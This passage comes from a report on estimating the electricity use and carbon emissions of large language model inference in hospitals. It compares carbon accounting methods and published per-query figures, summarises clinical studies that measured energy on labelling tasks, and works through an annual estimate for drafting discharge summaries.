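Location-based accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the data centre stands. Market-based accounting uses the carbon intensity of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, taking renewable energy certificates into account. For Google in 2024, the location-based figure is 345 g/kWh and the market-based figure is 94 g/kWh, so the estimated emissions of the same request are nearly four times as high with location-based accounting.

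Google's market-based figure was 135 g/kWh in 2023. About half of the 41 g fall came from a lower location-based intensity and half from more clean-energy purchases. ESG News' *Clarity AI Finds Data Center Emissions Gap Widening As AI Power Demand* reports that the gap between location-based and market-based emissions has widened since 2021 among companies that track both.

The case for market-based accounting is that it rewards companies for paying for clean electricity, which may help finance new wind and solar farms. But Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out Mistral's assessment, argues in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* that current rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation. Companies can match certificates to their electricity use over a whole year, so solar power from a July afternoon can cover a query answered on a December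 night.

The GHG Protocol has proposed that companies match their electricity purchases to their use hour by hour, and buy from sources that could deliver power to the data centre's grid. In *Shifting playbook for corporate power procurement*, Carbon Direct expects this to reveal a larger emissions gap than most company accounts now show. The public consultation received nearly 1,100 responses, many expressing concern about cost and missing data, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026). The standard is still being revised, and Llopis-Garcia gives late 2028 as the estimated publication date.

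Until then, a hospital comparing providers should use location-based figures for all of them. Otherwise it may choose the provider with the most certificates, even if that provider's model uses more electricity.

### Applying PUE once

Most published per-query energy estimates already include power usage effectiveness (PUE), so multiplying by PUE again overstates emissions. Jegham and colleagues' estimate of 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o query includes it, and at a carbon intensity of 350 g/kWh this corresponds to 0.147 g of emissions. Applying Microsoft's PUE of 1.12 again would raise the result to 0.165 g. Applying CLEER's default PUE of 1.45 would raise it by 45%.

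When a figure needs PUE, the right value depends on the building. Llopis-Garcia lists company averages of 1.09 for Google, 1.14 for Amazon and 1.17 for Microsoft, but an industry survey found a mean of 1.56. A small hospital server room may well be closer to the survey mean.

### Emissions from making the hardware

Embodied emissions come from manufacturing and transporting the equipment. In Llopis-Garcia's calculation, an eight-GPU server has embodied emissions of about 3,970 kg of CO2e. If it lasts five years, is busy 75% of the time and produces about 10,000 output tokens a second, it generates 1.2 trillion tokens. A 500-token answer's share of the embodied emissions is then 0.0017 g of CO2e.

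That share grows quickly if the server is lightly used. If a hospital's machine produced a hundredth as many tokens over its life, each answer would account for 0.17 g, more than the electricity emissions of the 0.3 Wh request on an average grid.

Reynolds (2025), in *Carbon Reporting Practices in the NHS*, repeats an estimate that making high-end processors roughly doubles the footprint of AI. For a busy data centre, this looks too high. Hardware and direct emissions make up 30% of Google's per-prompt emissions figure, partly because its market-based figure for electricity is so low. With a location-based figure, they would make up 11%. Llopis-Garcia puts manufacturing and data-centre construction together at about 4% of the total for a mid-sized model on the world-average grid. In Sweden, they add 54% to the emissions from electricity.

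Jegham and colleagues exclude embodied emissions because they lack data for particular servers and want to avoid overstating the result. This is reasonable for comparing electricity use, but their totals can't be used as life-cycle figures.

### Google's 0.03 g and Mistral's 1.14 g

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports 1.14 g of CO2e for a 400-token response from the company's Le Chat assistant. This is about 35 times Google's figure for a median prompt (0.033 g, published as 0.03 g). Much of the gap comes from differences in accounting, so it does not mean that Google's service is 35 times as efficient.

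Both figures include processors, cooling and hardware manufacturing, and both leave out training and users' devices. The main difference in method is that Mistral used a location-based emission factor for electricity and Google used a market-based one. Replacing Google's market-based 94 g/kWh with its location-based 345 g/kWh raises the estimate for a Gemini prompt to about 0.093 g.

Hardware emissions can also be subtracted from both figures, though only roughly for Mistral. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* reports that 85.5% of the model's total emissions came from development and use. If the rest is mostly from hardware and the same split applies to a single response, electricity accounts for about 0.97 g of the 1.14 g.

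| Basis | Gemini prompt | Le Chat response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, before rounding | 0.033 g | 1.14 g | 35 |
| Location-based electricity for both | 0.093 g | 1.14 g | 12 |
| Location-based electricity only | 0.083 g | about 0.97 g | 12 |

The remaining factor of 12 doesn't measure efficiency either. Google doesn't publish the number of tokens in its median prompt, Mistral doesn't publish its input length, and the models probably differ in size. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, according to *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*, while Google may serve its median prompt with a much smaller model. Mistral says impacts are roughly proportional to model size, so a tenfold difference in size could account for most of the gap.

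The two companies' servers may also run on different grids. Mistral gives no energy figure, but at 345 g/kWh, 0.97 g would correspond to 2.8 Wh, or about 25 J per token. In the batched test described earlier, the chips running Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, used about 7 J per output token, or 17 J when multiplied by Google's highest overhead ratio, 2.4. The Mistral estimate may be higher because its servers were lightly loaded, its grid emitted more than 345 g/kWh, or the response followed a long input. Mistral calls the study a first approximation and says it had to estimate the emissions from making GPUs.

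Jegham and colleagues cite Mistral's 1.14 g as support for their method, which estimates 1.09 g for 400 tokens. But unlike their estimate, Mistral's figure includes manufacturing. For electricity alone, the figures would be about 1.09 g for Jegham and colleagues and 0.97 g for Mistral. These are still close, but errors may have cancelled out, as with their match to Altman's figure.

### Where a hospital records the emissions

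Emissions accounts have three scopes. Scope 1 covers fuel the hospital burns, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers emissions elsewhere in its supply chain. According to Reynolds, which scope AI's emissions fall under in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) depends on who owns the servers.

| Arrangement | Electricity | Hardware manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the hospital's own server | Scope 2 | Scope 3, when the hospital buys the server |
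| Vendor's AI service | Scope 3 | Scope 3, if the estimate includes it |
| Free chatbot used by staff | Usually missing | Usually missing |

The hospital's electricity meter already measures the electricity used to run and cool the hospital's own server. A token-based estimate can show how much of that electricity the model used, but adding the estimate to the Scope 2 total would count the same electricity twice.

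NHS trusts, which run hospitals, must report their carbon footprint every year but don't have to list AI separately. They can estimate the emissions of a service they buy from the supplier's data, but few suppliers provide data for individual products. Trusts more often multiply their spending by a government emissions factor for the IT sector, in kilograms of CO2e per pound spent.

Llopis-Garcia compares a spending-based estimate with a token-based one in an invented example, where a firm pays €465 for 120 million tokens. A spending factor of 0.118 kg per euro, adjusted for inflation, gives 44.7 kg, while the token method gives 5.4 kg. Part of the gap arises because the spending factor also covers the provider's offices and other business. The token method also assumes very efficient servers. It would give about 15 kg if it used the average of the tested settings that were fast enough for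 live use. A hospital that switches to the token method should remove the same purchase from its spending-based total.

Emissions from free chatbots are harder to estimate. Reynolds estimates that ChatGPT use in UK general practice emits about 349 tonnes a year, assuming one query in 20% of appointments and 4.32 g per query. The 20% comes from a survey of how many practices use generative AI, not how often they use it. The emissions factor also looks high, since emitting that much at 350 g/kWh would take about 12 Wh per query. For the same 81 million queries, Google's figure of 0.03 g per query would give 2.4 tonnes, and Mistral's 1.14 g would give 92 tonnes.

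### Do providers have to supply the data?

Llopis-Garcia identifies no current rule that requires providers to tell customers how much energy they use per token. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy consumption, but they give this documentation to regulators on request. The requirement may also apply mainly to training, because the Act lists it among the details of how a company developed the model. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

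From 2027, European sustainability reporting rules will require the largest companies to report emissions from purchased cloud and data-centre services as a separate item where material. This could include a large private hospital group, but the rules don't require the AI provider to supply the figures. In April 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions, and on a possible label. A label might give hospitals a figure for each model, but they would still need their own token counts and the right carbon intensity.

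Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer cloud customers emissions dashboards, but Llopis-Garcia found that as of October 2026 none of them broke AI use down by model. Google came closest, with a separate line for its Gemini API.

For now, a hospital's best chance of getting data is through its vendor contract. Reynolds proposes clauses that require vendors to disclose energy or emissions from training, retraining and inference, along with the carbon intensity of their data centres. For a token-based estimate, the most useful items would be token counts by model, the region that handles the requests, and energy per million input and output tokens. The vendor should also state whether its energy figure accounts for PUE and whether its carbon figure is location-based.

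Researchers can disclose more about their own work without waiting for vendors. Mozafari, who developed an open-access calculator for AI's environmental footprint, proposes a minimum set of data for studies to report.

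## Clinical studies that measured energy directly

A few research groups have measured the energy open-weight models use on clinical tasks, so they didn't have to guess the model's size, hardware or batch size. Most ran one request at a time on a workstation or a rented server, which limits how well their figures apply to a provider's data centre.

### Labelling 2,923 CT reports in Heidelberg

*How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of turning CT reports into structured data. The 2,923 reports, one per patient, came from a network of 14 hospitals and concerned pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Each report needed 14 labels, including the extent of the clot and signs of heart strain.

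Eight radiologists divided the reports among themselves and labelled them by hand. A rule-based extractor, a program that looks for fixed patterns of text, also labelled every report and flagged any entry it could not interpret. Each of 22 language models, 18 open-weight and four closed models from the GPT-4 family, labelled all the reports on its own. The fourth workflow was a hybrid in which the extractor ran first and a language model handled only the flagged entries.

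The table gives averages for each group. A report counts as correct only if all 14 labels are right.

| Workflow | Correct reports | Time for all reports | Direct cost | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 95.0% | 32.8 h | €1,229.50 | – |
| Rules only | 91.3% | 0.77 s | – | – |
| Open-weight model only | 84.1% | 14.0 h | €1.60 | 1.4 kg |
| Closed model only | 89.8% | 5.4 h | €7.40 | – |
| Rules, then open-weight model | 98.4% | 2.0 h | €0.20 | 0.2 kg |
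| Rules, then closed model | 98.9% | 0.8 h | €1.10 | – |

A few slow models raise the averages. The median open-weight model emitted 0.82 kg when it labelled every report and 0.12 kg when it received only the reports that the rules failed to label. Across all 22 models, median time fell from 6.7 hours to about one hour and median cost from €1.19 to €0.17. Emissions, time and cost all fell to roughly a seventh, which suggests that about one report in seven needed a model.

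The hybrids' overall accuracy of 98.5% is higher than the radiologists', but the reference standard favours the hybrids. Two senior radiologists checked only the entries that the rules had flagged, and Fink and colleagues accepted all the other rule-based labels as correct. A model or radiologist who disagreed with the rules on an unflagged entry was therefore always marked wrong, even if the rules were mistaken. Fink and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. It doesn't affect the measured saving in emissions, which comes from calling the model less often.

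The choice of model also made a large difference. These are the results for some of the models that combined good accuracy with low resource use when working alone, along with two very small ones:

| Model | Correct reports | Seconds per report | CO2 per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.3% | 3.1 | 0.09 g |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 78.6% | 3.3 | 0.09 g |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.6% | 8.3 | 0.23 g |
| Qwen3 14B | 95.5% | 11.9 | 0.33 g |
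| Qwen3 32B | 94.1% | 24.6 | 0.70 g |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.1% | 6.5 | – |

The 14-billion-parameter model was at least as accurate as the 32-billion one and emitted less than half as much carbon. Going from 1.7 to 0.6 billion parameters reduced emissions by almost nothing and more than doubled the number of wrong reports.

Each open-weight model in the table emitted about 0.028 g per second. *Tug of Watts* (Sudhi, Billi and colleagues, 2026) puts Germany's carbon intensity at 328 g/kWh, which implies that the workstation drew about 300 W whichever model it ran. Response time is therefore a good proxy for energy on a machine that handles one request at a time. It can't be converted to energy in the same way for GPT-4.1-mini, because the provider's hardware and batch size are unknown.

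#### A narrow system boundary

The workstation had an NVIDIA Quadro RTX 8000 graphics card. The program pyJoules read energy counters for the card and the processor during each call, and Fink and colleagues multiplied the result by the German grid's emission factor. They left out cooling, hardware manufacturing, idle time, model training and the work of writing the rules. They also left the closed models' emissions blank because the provider published no energy data. The study also lacks the radiologists' emissions, so it can't show whether a model emits less than a person doing the same work.

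The energy a machine uses while idle could easily exceed everything the study measured. At 328 g/kWh, the hybrid's 0.12 kg of emissions is equivalent to 0.37 kWh. A workstation that draws 80 W while idle, an invented but plausible figure, would use that much in under five hours and about 700 kWh in a year. If a hospital left the machine on all year for this one job, switching to the hybrid would barely change its electricity bill. Fink and colleagues suggest running the work in scheduled batches and monitoring how much the machine is used.

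Manufacturing hardware can also add to the carbon footprint. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026), a non-clinical study of text classification, reports emissions of about 2,159 kg from making one GPU server and around 1 kg from the study's 15 GPU-hours of computing. It calls the electricity negligible by comparison, but the server is also used for other work. If the server ran continuously for five years, the manufacturing emissions attributable to 15 hours of use would be about 0.7 kg, similar to the emissions from the electricity.

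### Answering patients' questions before a procedure

*A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (Sato, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) presents a Japanese-language system for patients awaiting a tooth extraction or a gastroscopy, a camera examination of the stomach. A small classifier with 0.56 billion parameters compares each message with a list of questions that clinicians have answered. If it finds a close match, the system returns the clinicians' answer word for word. The system treats any other message as small talk and passes it to an 8-billion-parameter language model, which writes a reply.

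The researchers measured the power draw of an RTX 3080 graphics card once a second over 200 clinical messages and 200 small-talk messages. A clinical reply used 2.23 mWh and took 0.1 seconds, while a generated reply to small talk used 168 mWh and took 8.5 seconds. At Japan's carbon intensity of 423 g/kWh, that is 0.9 and 71 mg of CO2. Even if only one message in five were small talk, generating those replies would account for over 90% of the energy.

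Part of the 75-fold gap probably comes from an inefficient set-up. The generated replies are a sentence or two long. If they average 30 tokens, each token used about 20 J, eight times the 2.48 J that Zähl and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter model on another consumer card. At that lower rate, a generated reply would use about nine times as much energy as a retrieved one. The language model needed up to 14 GiB of graphics memory, more than a desktop RTX 3080 has, so the card may have been a laptop version that was short of memory.

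The classifier sorted 393 of 400 test messages correctly, compared with 394 for GPT-4o and all 400 for Gemini. Three of its seven errors were clinical questions sent to the small-talk model, including one about numbness in the tongue or lips. The messages were synthetic, and the test covered only the sorting, so it doesn't show how often a patient would get the right answer from the list.

Sato and colleagues also list Google's figure of 240 mWh for a median Gemini prompt. The local language model's figure of 168 mWh is about 30% lower, but it covers only the graphics card, while Google's covers the whole service. Google's AI chips alone account for 140 mWh, which is less than the local card. The prompts differ too, since the local model was only making small talk. Sato and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a like-for-like comparison, and the figures don't establish whether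 local or cloud processing uses less energy for the same question.

### Model size, accuracy and energy

An early study of this trade-off in radiology, led by Florence Doo at the University of Maryland, tested models on chest radiograph reports. AuntMinnie's *Using smaller LLMs for imaging translates to better sustainability* reports that a fine-tuned model (one trained further after its original training) used 0.13 kWh, while an equally accurate general-purpose model used 0.59 kWh. Both models had 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the 78% saving. Shorter answers are a likely cause.

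*Evaluating Performance and Environmental Impact* (Vahdati, 2024) compared a smaller and a larger model at detecting acute fractures of the neck vertebrae in reports. Zephyr 7B was right in 94% of cases and used 0.42 kWh, while Llama 3 70B was right in 92% and used 1.17 kWh. The task required only a yes-or-no answer, which left the larger model little chance to do better.

Later work on chest radiographs found more benefit from larger models. Dharmam Savani, who had worked with Doo on the 2024 study, presented results for 3,660 reports and 13 diseases in June 2026 (covered in AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, 2026). On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false findings, Qwen 2.5 models scored 0.47 with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.66 with 7 billion, 0.68 with 14 billion and 0.80 with 32 billion. CheXpert, an older and widely used rule-based program, scored 0.55, so a hospital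 that picked the smallest Qwen model to save energy would have had worse results than with CheXpert.

Savani's team also tested DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models of similar sizes, which used two to three times as much energy as the standard models but improved F1 by only about 1.5% at 14 billion parameters. Doo's study had favoured a small fine-tuned model over a general one. Savani's newer results suggest that a larger standard model can be worth the extra energy on free-text reports, but that reasoning adds little to simple labelling.

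#### Medical exam questions

Sudhi and colleagues measured the energy use of 13 models with 0.27 to 14 billion parameters on medical question-answering tests. They used CodeCarbon on a server with one NVIDIA A40 graphics card. CodeCarbon measured the card's power but estimated the processor's from its load and the memory's from the amount installed.

Accuracy mostly rose with model size, but energy use also depended on the model family. Llama 3.1 8B used less energy for the tests than Qwen3 8B (0.038 kWh against 0.066 kWh) and was slightly more accurate (69.6% against 67.1%).

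Among the fine-tuned Qwen3 models, going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters raised energy use by 187% and accuracy by 64%, from 49.5% to 81.0%. Sudhi and colleagues call the environmental impact disproportionate, but comparing the two percentages is questionable because accuracy can't exceed 100%, while energy use has no limit. The same change cut wrong answers from about 50% to 19%, which a clinician might consider well worth an extra 0.058 kWh.

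Fine-tuning raised the energy used to answer the questions in 12 of the 13 models, by up to 75%, whereas in Doo's study it saved energy. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, adds a small set of weights to a model, and the software probably ran these as a separate step instead of merging them with the original weights. Fine-tuning could still help a hospital use a smaller model. The fine-tuned Qwen3 4B got 74.2% of the questions right using 0.054 kWh, while Qwen3 14B without fine-tuning got 74.7% right using 0.077 kWh.

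#### Psychiatric records in Spanish

Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, looked for 109 symptoms and other concepts in records from two psychiatric hospitals in Colombia. They compared the energy use of 11 open-weight models on a rented Amazon server that had four NVIDIA A10G cards. Llama 3 70B took 81 seconds and used 12.2 Wh to check 100 documents for one concept, nearly seven times the energy of Llama 3 8B.

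The larger model was more accurate before fine-tuning, with an average F1 of 0.53 against 0.39. After fine-tuning, the smaller one was slightly ahead, at 0.82 against 0.79. A pattern-matching tool the researchers had built from the same hospital's annotated records scored 0.85, higher than every model that had not been fine-tuned and just below the best fine-tuned ones, which scored 0.86. As in Heidelberg, though, people had to do a lot of work before the rules could save any electricity.

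Prompt design can affect energy use more than the choice of model. The energy test covered one concept per prompt, so checking a million documents for all 109 concepts would take the 70-billion-parameter model about 13,000 kWh. The fine-tuned models process each document only once and list every concept they find in one answer. Frydman-Gani and colleagues didn't measure the energy this uses, but it should be far lower per concept.

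Fine-tuning can use little electricity. Adapting a 24-billion-parameter model took about four hours on one GPU. If the GPU drew 300 W, that would be 1.2 kWh, about as much as the 70-billion-parameter model would use for 10,000 single-concept checks.

### When researchers have only the runtime

Energy use can be hard to measure even when a model runs locally. Bannour, Assié and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction*, used four open-weight models with 33 to 73 billion parameters to find the dates of symptoms and rare-disease diagnoses in French hospital reports. Their shared server queued requests and loaded models as needed, which made reliable measurement difficult, so they used Green Algorithms, a calculator that estimates emissions from runtime, hardware and location.

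All the experiments together emitted an estimated 21 kg of CO2e. More than 15 kg came from running Qwen2.5 on 120 English discharge summaries, and about 5 kg came from testing four models, each with eight versions of the prompt, on 42 French reports. Running one model with one prompt on all the French reports therefore emitted about 0.16 kg on average, or 3.7 g per report. That is 11 times the figure for Qwen3 14B in Heidelberg, even though France's electricity is much cleaner than Germany's. The models tested on the French reports were larger and answered a separate question about each symptom or disease. The estimate would also be too high if the recorded runtime included time spent waiting in the queue.

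Longer prompts and answers raised emissions but did not always improve performance. Adding worked examples raised Qwen2.5's best F1 for diagnoses from 0.68 to 0.72 but lowered it for symptoms from 0.61 to 0.60. Asking the model to explain its answer also raised emissions but often made the results more precise.

The two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, each emitted less than 1 kg on the French reports, compared with 1.5 kg for Qwen2.5 and 2.3 kg for Llama 3.3. Bannour and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models emitted less because the study limited their output to 2,000 tokens. The reasoning models also had less than half as many parameters as the other two, so the result doesn't show that reasoning saves energy.

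On this task, a simple rule that linked each symptom or disease to the nearest date scored 0.48 for diagnoses and 0.24 for symptoms, well below the best language models. The Heidelberg reports followed a template with fixed entries, whereas a date in a French narrative could be a page away from its symptom. Rules can replace a model where the text is predictable, and a hospital has to test whether they work on its own documents.

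#### An assumed 30 watts

Elvas and Carvalho (2026), in *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, compared a Portuguese medical model, MediAlbertina, with four Llama models on 20 clinical notes. They ran the models on a laptop without a separate graphics card and assumed that its processor always drew 30 W.

| Model | F1 | Time for 20 notes | Estimated energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediAlbertina 1.5B | 0.430 | 79 s | 0.66 Wh |
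| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.096 | 1,791 s | 14.9 Wh |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.123 | 4,897 s | 40.8 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.097 | 6,163 s | 51 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.097 | 7,476 s | 62.3 Wh |

Because the calculation uses a constant power, the energy column only repeats the time column in other units. The real differences between models could be larger or smaller if the processor drew more power for some than for others. Elvas and Carvalho state that these are estimates, not measurements.

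MediAlbertina labels the words already in the note, a task its developers had trained it to do. The Llama models instead generated a structured list one token at a time, given only instructions and two examples. If the list was unusable, the software retried up to three times before switching to a fallback prompt. The comparison supports using a specialised labelling model for this job, but it doesn't show how well a fine-tuned Llama would do.

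### How far do workstation figures apply to a data centre?

The energy per item in these studies depends more on the task and the hardware than on the number of parameters.

| Study | Model and task | Hardware | Energy per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frydman-Gani and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, one yes-or-no question about one document | Four A10G cards | 0.12 Wh |
| Sato and colleagues | 8B model, one line of small talk | RTX 3080 | 0.17 Wh |
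| Fink and colleagues | Qwen3 14B, 14 labels for one report | RTX 8000 | about 1 Wh |
| Elvas and Carvalho | Llama 3.1 8B, all medical terms in one note | Laptop processor | 3.1 Wh (assumed power) |

No single energy figure for a "clinical query" could represent all four tasks. The largest model used the least energy because it only had to answer yes or no. The laptop drew the least power but used the most energy per item because it took so long to run. Zähl and colleagues cite earlier benchmarking in which energy use also correlated more closely with output length and response time than with features of the input.

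Suppose a hospital moved the Heidelberg task to a provider that ran the same Qwen3 14B on busy servers. Yang and Armour's range for the saving on a saturated server is a factor of 2.9 to 18.5, which would reduce the workstation's 1 Wh to between 0.05 and 0.34 Wh. The workstation figure omits overhead, and multiplying by Google's highest overhead ratio, 2.4, raises the estimate to between 0.13 and 0.83 Wh. The local measurement would therefore be about 1.2 to 7.7 times the provider's figure. Newer chips could lower the provider's figure further. For a closed model such as GPT-4.1-mini, the unknown size adds a separate error that could go in either direction.

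The correction also depends on the task, because batching saves much more energy in decode than in prefill. The yes-or-no questions about psychiatric records required almost no generated text, so moving them to a busy server would probably save less than moving a task with long answers. A hospital that measured both tasks locally and divided both results by the same number to estimate server energy would underestimate the energy of the yes-or-no task.

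Ratios between two workflows that use the same model are easier to transfer. In Heidelberg, the average cost of the closed models fell by 85%, from €7.40 to €1.10, when they received only the cases that the rules had failed to handle. The provider charged by the token, so if the mix of input and output stayed similar, the number of tokens must have fallen by about as much. Energy use should then have fallen by a similar share, regardless of the energy used per token. This is good evidence that the hybrid workflow reduced the closed models' emissions, although the amount in grams remains unknown.

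Rankings of different models are less reliable. A small model that uses less energy than a large one on a workstation may have a much smaller advantage in a data centre, where large batches make better use of the large model's hardware. Providers may also run the two models on different chips. Four of the clinical studies used Ollama, a program for running models locally, whereas large services use software built to handle many requests at once.

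Measuring on a shared service would avoid some of these differences, but a researcher has to separate one user's energy from everyone else's. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* tested the accuracy of models with 27 and 397 billion parameters on a shared service, then measured power on dedicated cards so that the readings would cover only one workload. Those cards ran much smaller models, so the power readings don't apply to the models tested for accuracy.

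Simulation is another option. *Quantifying the Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions of LLM Inference via Simulations* (2025) adds a power model to server simulation software, so users can vary the batch size, request length and how a model is split across chips. A hospital could instead process its own documents with an open-weight model on a rented server, first one at a time and then in increasingly large batches. This would show how much its own mix of long records and short answers gains from batching, although the hospital still wouldn't know the provider's actual batch size.

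## A worked estimate for a closed model in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a closed model to draft 100,000 discharge summaries a year. Each request contains 3,000 uncached input tokens of notes and instructions, and the model returns 500 output tokens without any hidden reasoning. The hospital can read the token counts from its usage records and time the responses, but it doesn't know the model's size, which chips it runs on or how many requests share those chips. The case and its token counts are invented.

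The estimates below include the chips, the rest of each server, idle machines and the building's overheads. They leave out training, hardware manufacturing, networks and the hospital's own computers.

### Three ways to estimate the energy

The simple token formula from Vartziotis and colleagues needs only a parameter count. For a prompt of 3,000 tokens, it gives each input token 1.8 times the energy of an output token. With 100 billion active parameters, which is Epoch AI's guess for GPT-4o, the calculation is:

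output token = 0.52 pJ × 6 × 100 billion = 0.31 J

input token = 1.8 × 0.31 J = 0.56 J

summary = 3,000 input tokens + 500 output tokens = about 1,840 J, or 0.51 Wh

This figure covers only GPU energy. Multiplying it by 1.7, the ratio of total to chip energy across Google's fleet, gives 0.87 Wh. The low estimate assumes 20 billion active parameters and the high one 300 billion, both earlier guesses about OpenAI's models.

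For the time-based estimate, suppose the answer starts after one second and then arrives at 100 tokens a second, taking six seconds in all. Jegham and colleagues assume eight requests share a server, which gives each request about 0.73 kW including cooling. Six seconds at that power is 1.22 Wh. Idle machines add about a tenth in Google's breakdown, which brings the total to 1.34 Wh. The low estimate uses 64 requests per server and the high one uses 4.

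The third estimate borrows a figure from similar open-weight models. Microsoft's researchers put the median query at 0.31 Wh for models with more than 200 billion parameters, but their query has only 500 input tokens and typically 300 output tokens. To rescale it, the hospital can convert input tokens into the number of output tokens that would use the same energy. If an output token uses 8.4 times as much as an input token, as in Caravaca and colleagues' batched tests, then:

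discharge summary = 500 + 3,000 ÷ 8.4 = 857 output-token equivalents

Microsoft's query = 300 + 500 ÷ 8.4 = 360 output-token equivalents

0.31 Wh × 857 ÷ 360 = 0.74 Wh

Adding 10% for idle machines gives 0.81 Wh. The low estimate uses Microsoft's median for Llama 3.1 70B (0.09 Wh) and an energy ratio of 35. The high estimate uses the median for Llama 3.1 405B (0.39 Wh) and a ratio of 1.1.

The table converts electricity into emissions at 350 g of CO2e per kWh, the location-based figure that Jegham and colleagues use for Microsoft's data centres. Each cell gives the low, central and high values.

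| Method | Wh per summary | kWh per year | kg CO2e per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token formula | 0.17 / 0.87 / 2.6 | 17 / 87 / 261 | 6 / 30 / 91 |
| Response time | 0.17 / 1.34 / 2.4 | 17 / 134 / 243 | 6 / 47 / 85 |
| Similar open models | 0.18 / 0.81 / 1.8 | 18 / 81 / 183 | 6 / 28 / 64 |

The three central values are within a factor of 1.7 of one another, but this is partly luck, because the share of energy that goes to reading the notes differs widely between the methods. It is 92% of the GPU energy in the token formula and 42% in the open-model estimate. In the time-based estimate it can't be more than 17%, because the answer starts after the first of the six seconds. Halving the notes would save 61% of the energy by the token formula, 21% by the open-model estimate and at most 8% by the time-based estimate. The token formula's saving is more than half because its input multiplier also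 drops from 1.8 to 1.2 for the shorter prompt.

A different formula could also change the total considerably. Johnson's square-root formula gives 2.5 Wh for the same request and parameter count (100 billion).

Formulas predict energy use much more accurately when the model's design is public. In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) predicted the energy use of 13 dense open-weight models on H100 chips with an average error of 12%, without refitting the formula to each model. The formula has no term for batch size, and it requires the number of layers, the width of the model and the type of attention, none of which a hospital can look up for a closed model.

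### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the open-model estimate of 81 kWh and 28 kg because its treatment of input and output tokens is based on measurements. Each row changes one assumption. The rows are ordered by the spread between their lowest and highest results, including the starting value.

| Assumption changed | kWh per year | kg CO2e per year | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
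| Grid: 27 g/kWh (Quebec) or 640 g/kWh (on-site gas) | 81 | 2 or 52 | 24-fold, emissions only |
| Model size: a fifth or three times as large | 16 or 244 | 6 or 85 | 15-fold |
| Batch size: one request at a time | 537 | 188 | 6.6-fold |
| Input: 30,000 tokens | 386 | 135 | 4.8-fold |
| Reasoning: 2,000 hidden tokens | 271 | 95 | 3.3-fold |

The grid ranks first mainly because Quebec's electricity is so clean. Changing the grid can lower the emissions a great deal but raises them by less than a factor of two. Batch size can raise them the most.

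The hospital can also reduce this uncertainty. Its usage records show the input and reasoning tokens, and its contract may name the region. If the region is unknown, the world average of 483 g/kWh gives 39 kg. Model size and batch size are the two large unknowns that only the provider can settle.

*Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* (Mozafari, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks the sources of uncertainty differently. In its footprint calculator, the grid and PUE dominate, which makes sense because users enter their own hardware and running time. For a closed model, raising the PUE from 1.1 to 1.7, the range the paper tested, changes the result only about 1.5-fold, which is small compared with the uncertainty about model size.

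The batch-size row uses Yang and Armour's average penalty for handling one request at a time, which may be too high for a task with so much input. The row is more relevant to a hospital that pays for dedicated servers and leaves them mostly idle than to a busy provider.

The 3,000 input tokens may be too few. *Overuse of AI in healthcare will increase CO2 emissions* notes that one patient's documentation can reach tens of thousands of words by the end of a hospital stay. If the software sends all of it, the input could exceed 30,000 tokens.

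The estimated effect of reasoning depends heavily on the method. Adding 2,000 reasoning tokens multiplies the token formula's result by only 1.3, because the formula assigns less energy to an output token than to an input token. It multiplies the time-based result by 4.3, because the answer takes 26 seconds instead of six. The open-model figure is 3.3, which may be somewhat low because it ignores the growing cache. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues found that energy rose faster than accuracy as they allowed more reasoning. Accuracy per joule was highest at an intermediate reasoning limit and up to 3.1 times lower at the extremes, so a hospital should test a medium effort setting before paying for the highest.

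An agent that gathers the notes in several steps would raise the total more than reasoning does. In the same study, agent requests used 13 times as much energy as ordinary requests, or 4.8 times as much with caching. Caching removed 93% of the energy for processing the input, but the model still had to read the long cache for every token it generated.

### The annual total beside an MRI scan

Reynolds equates 349 tonnes of emissions with about 20,000 MRI scans, which implies roughly 17 kg per scan. The three central estimates for the discharge summaries, 28 to 47 kg a year, therefore equal two or three scans. The highest value from any of the three methods, 91 kg, equals about five. The scan figure comes from an Australian study, and a scan on a cleaner grid would emit less.

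In a deliberately pessimistic case, the model is three times as large as assumed, handles one request at a time, writes 2,000 reasoning tokens for every summary and runs on electricity from gas. Multiplying these effects gives about 5,400 kWh and 3.4 tonnes of emissions a year, as much as 200 scans, which one scanner would do in ten working days at an assumed 20 scans a day. The electricity used to write the summaries is therefore very unlikely to add much to the hospital's footprint, and the hospital can decide whether to use the model on grounds of accuracy, safety and cost. Sending whole records to an agent would need a new estimate.

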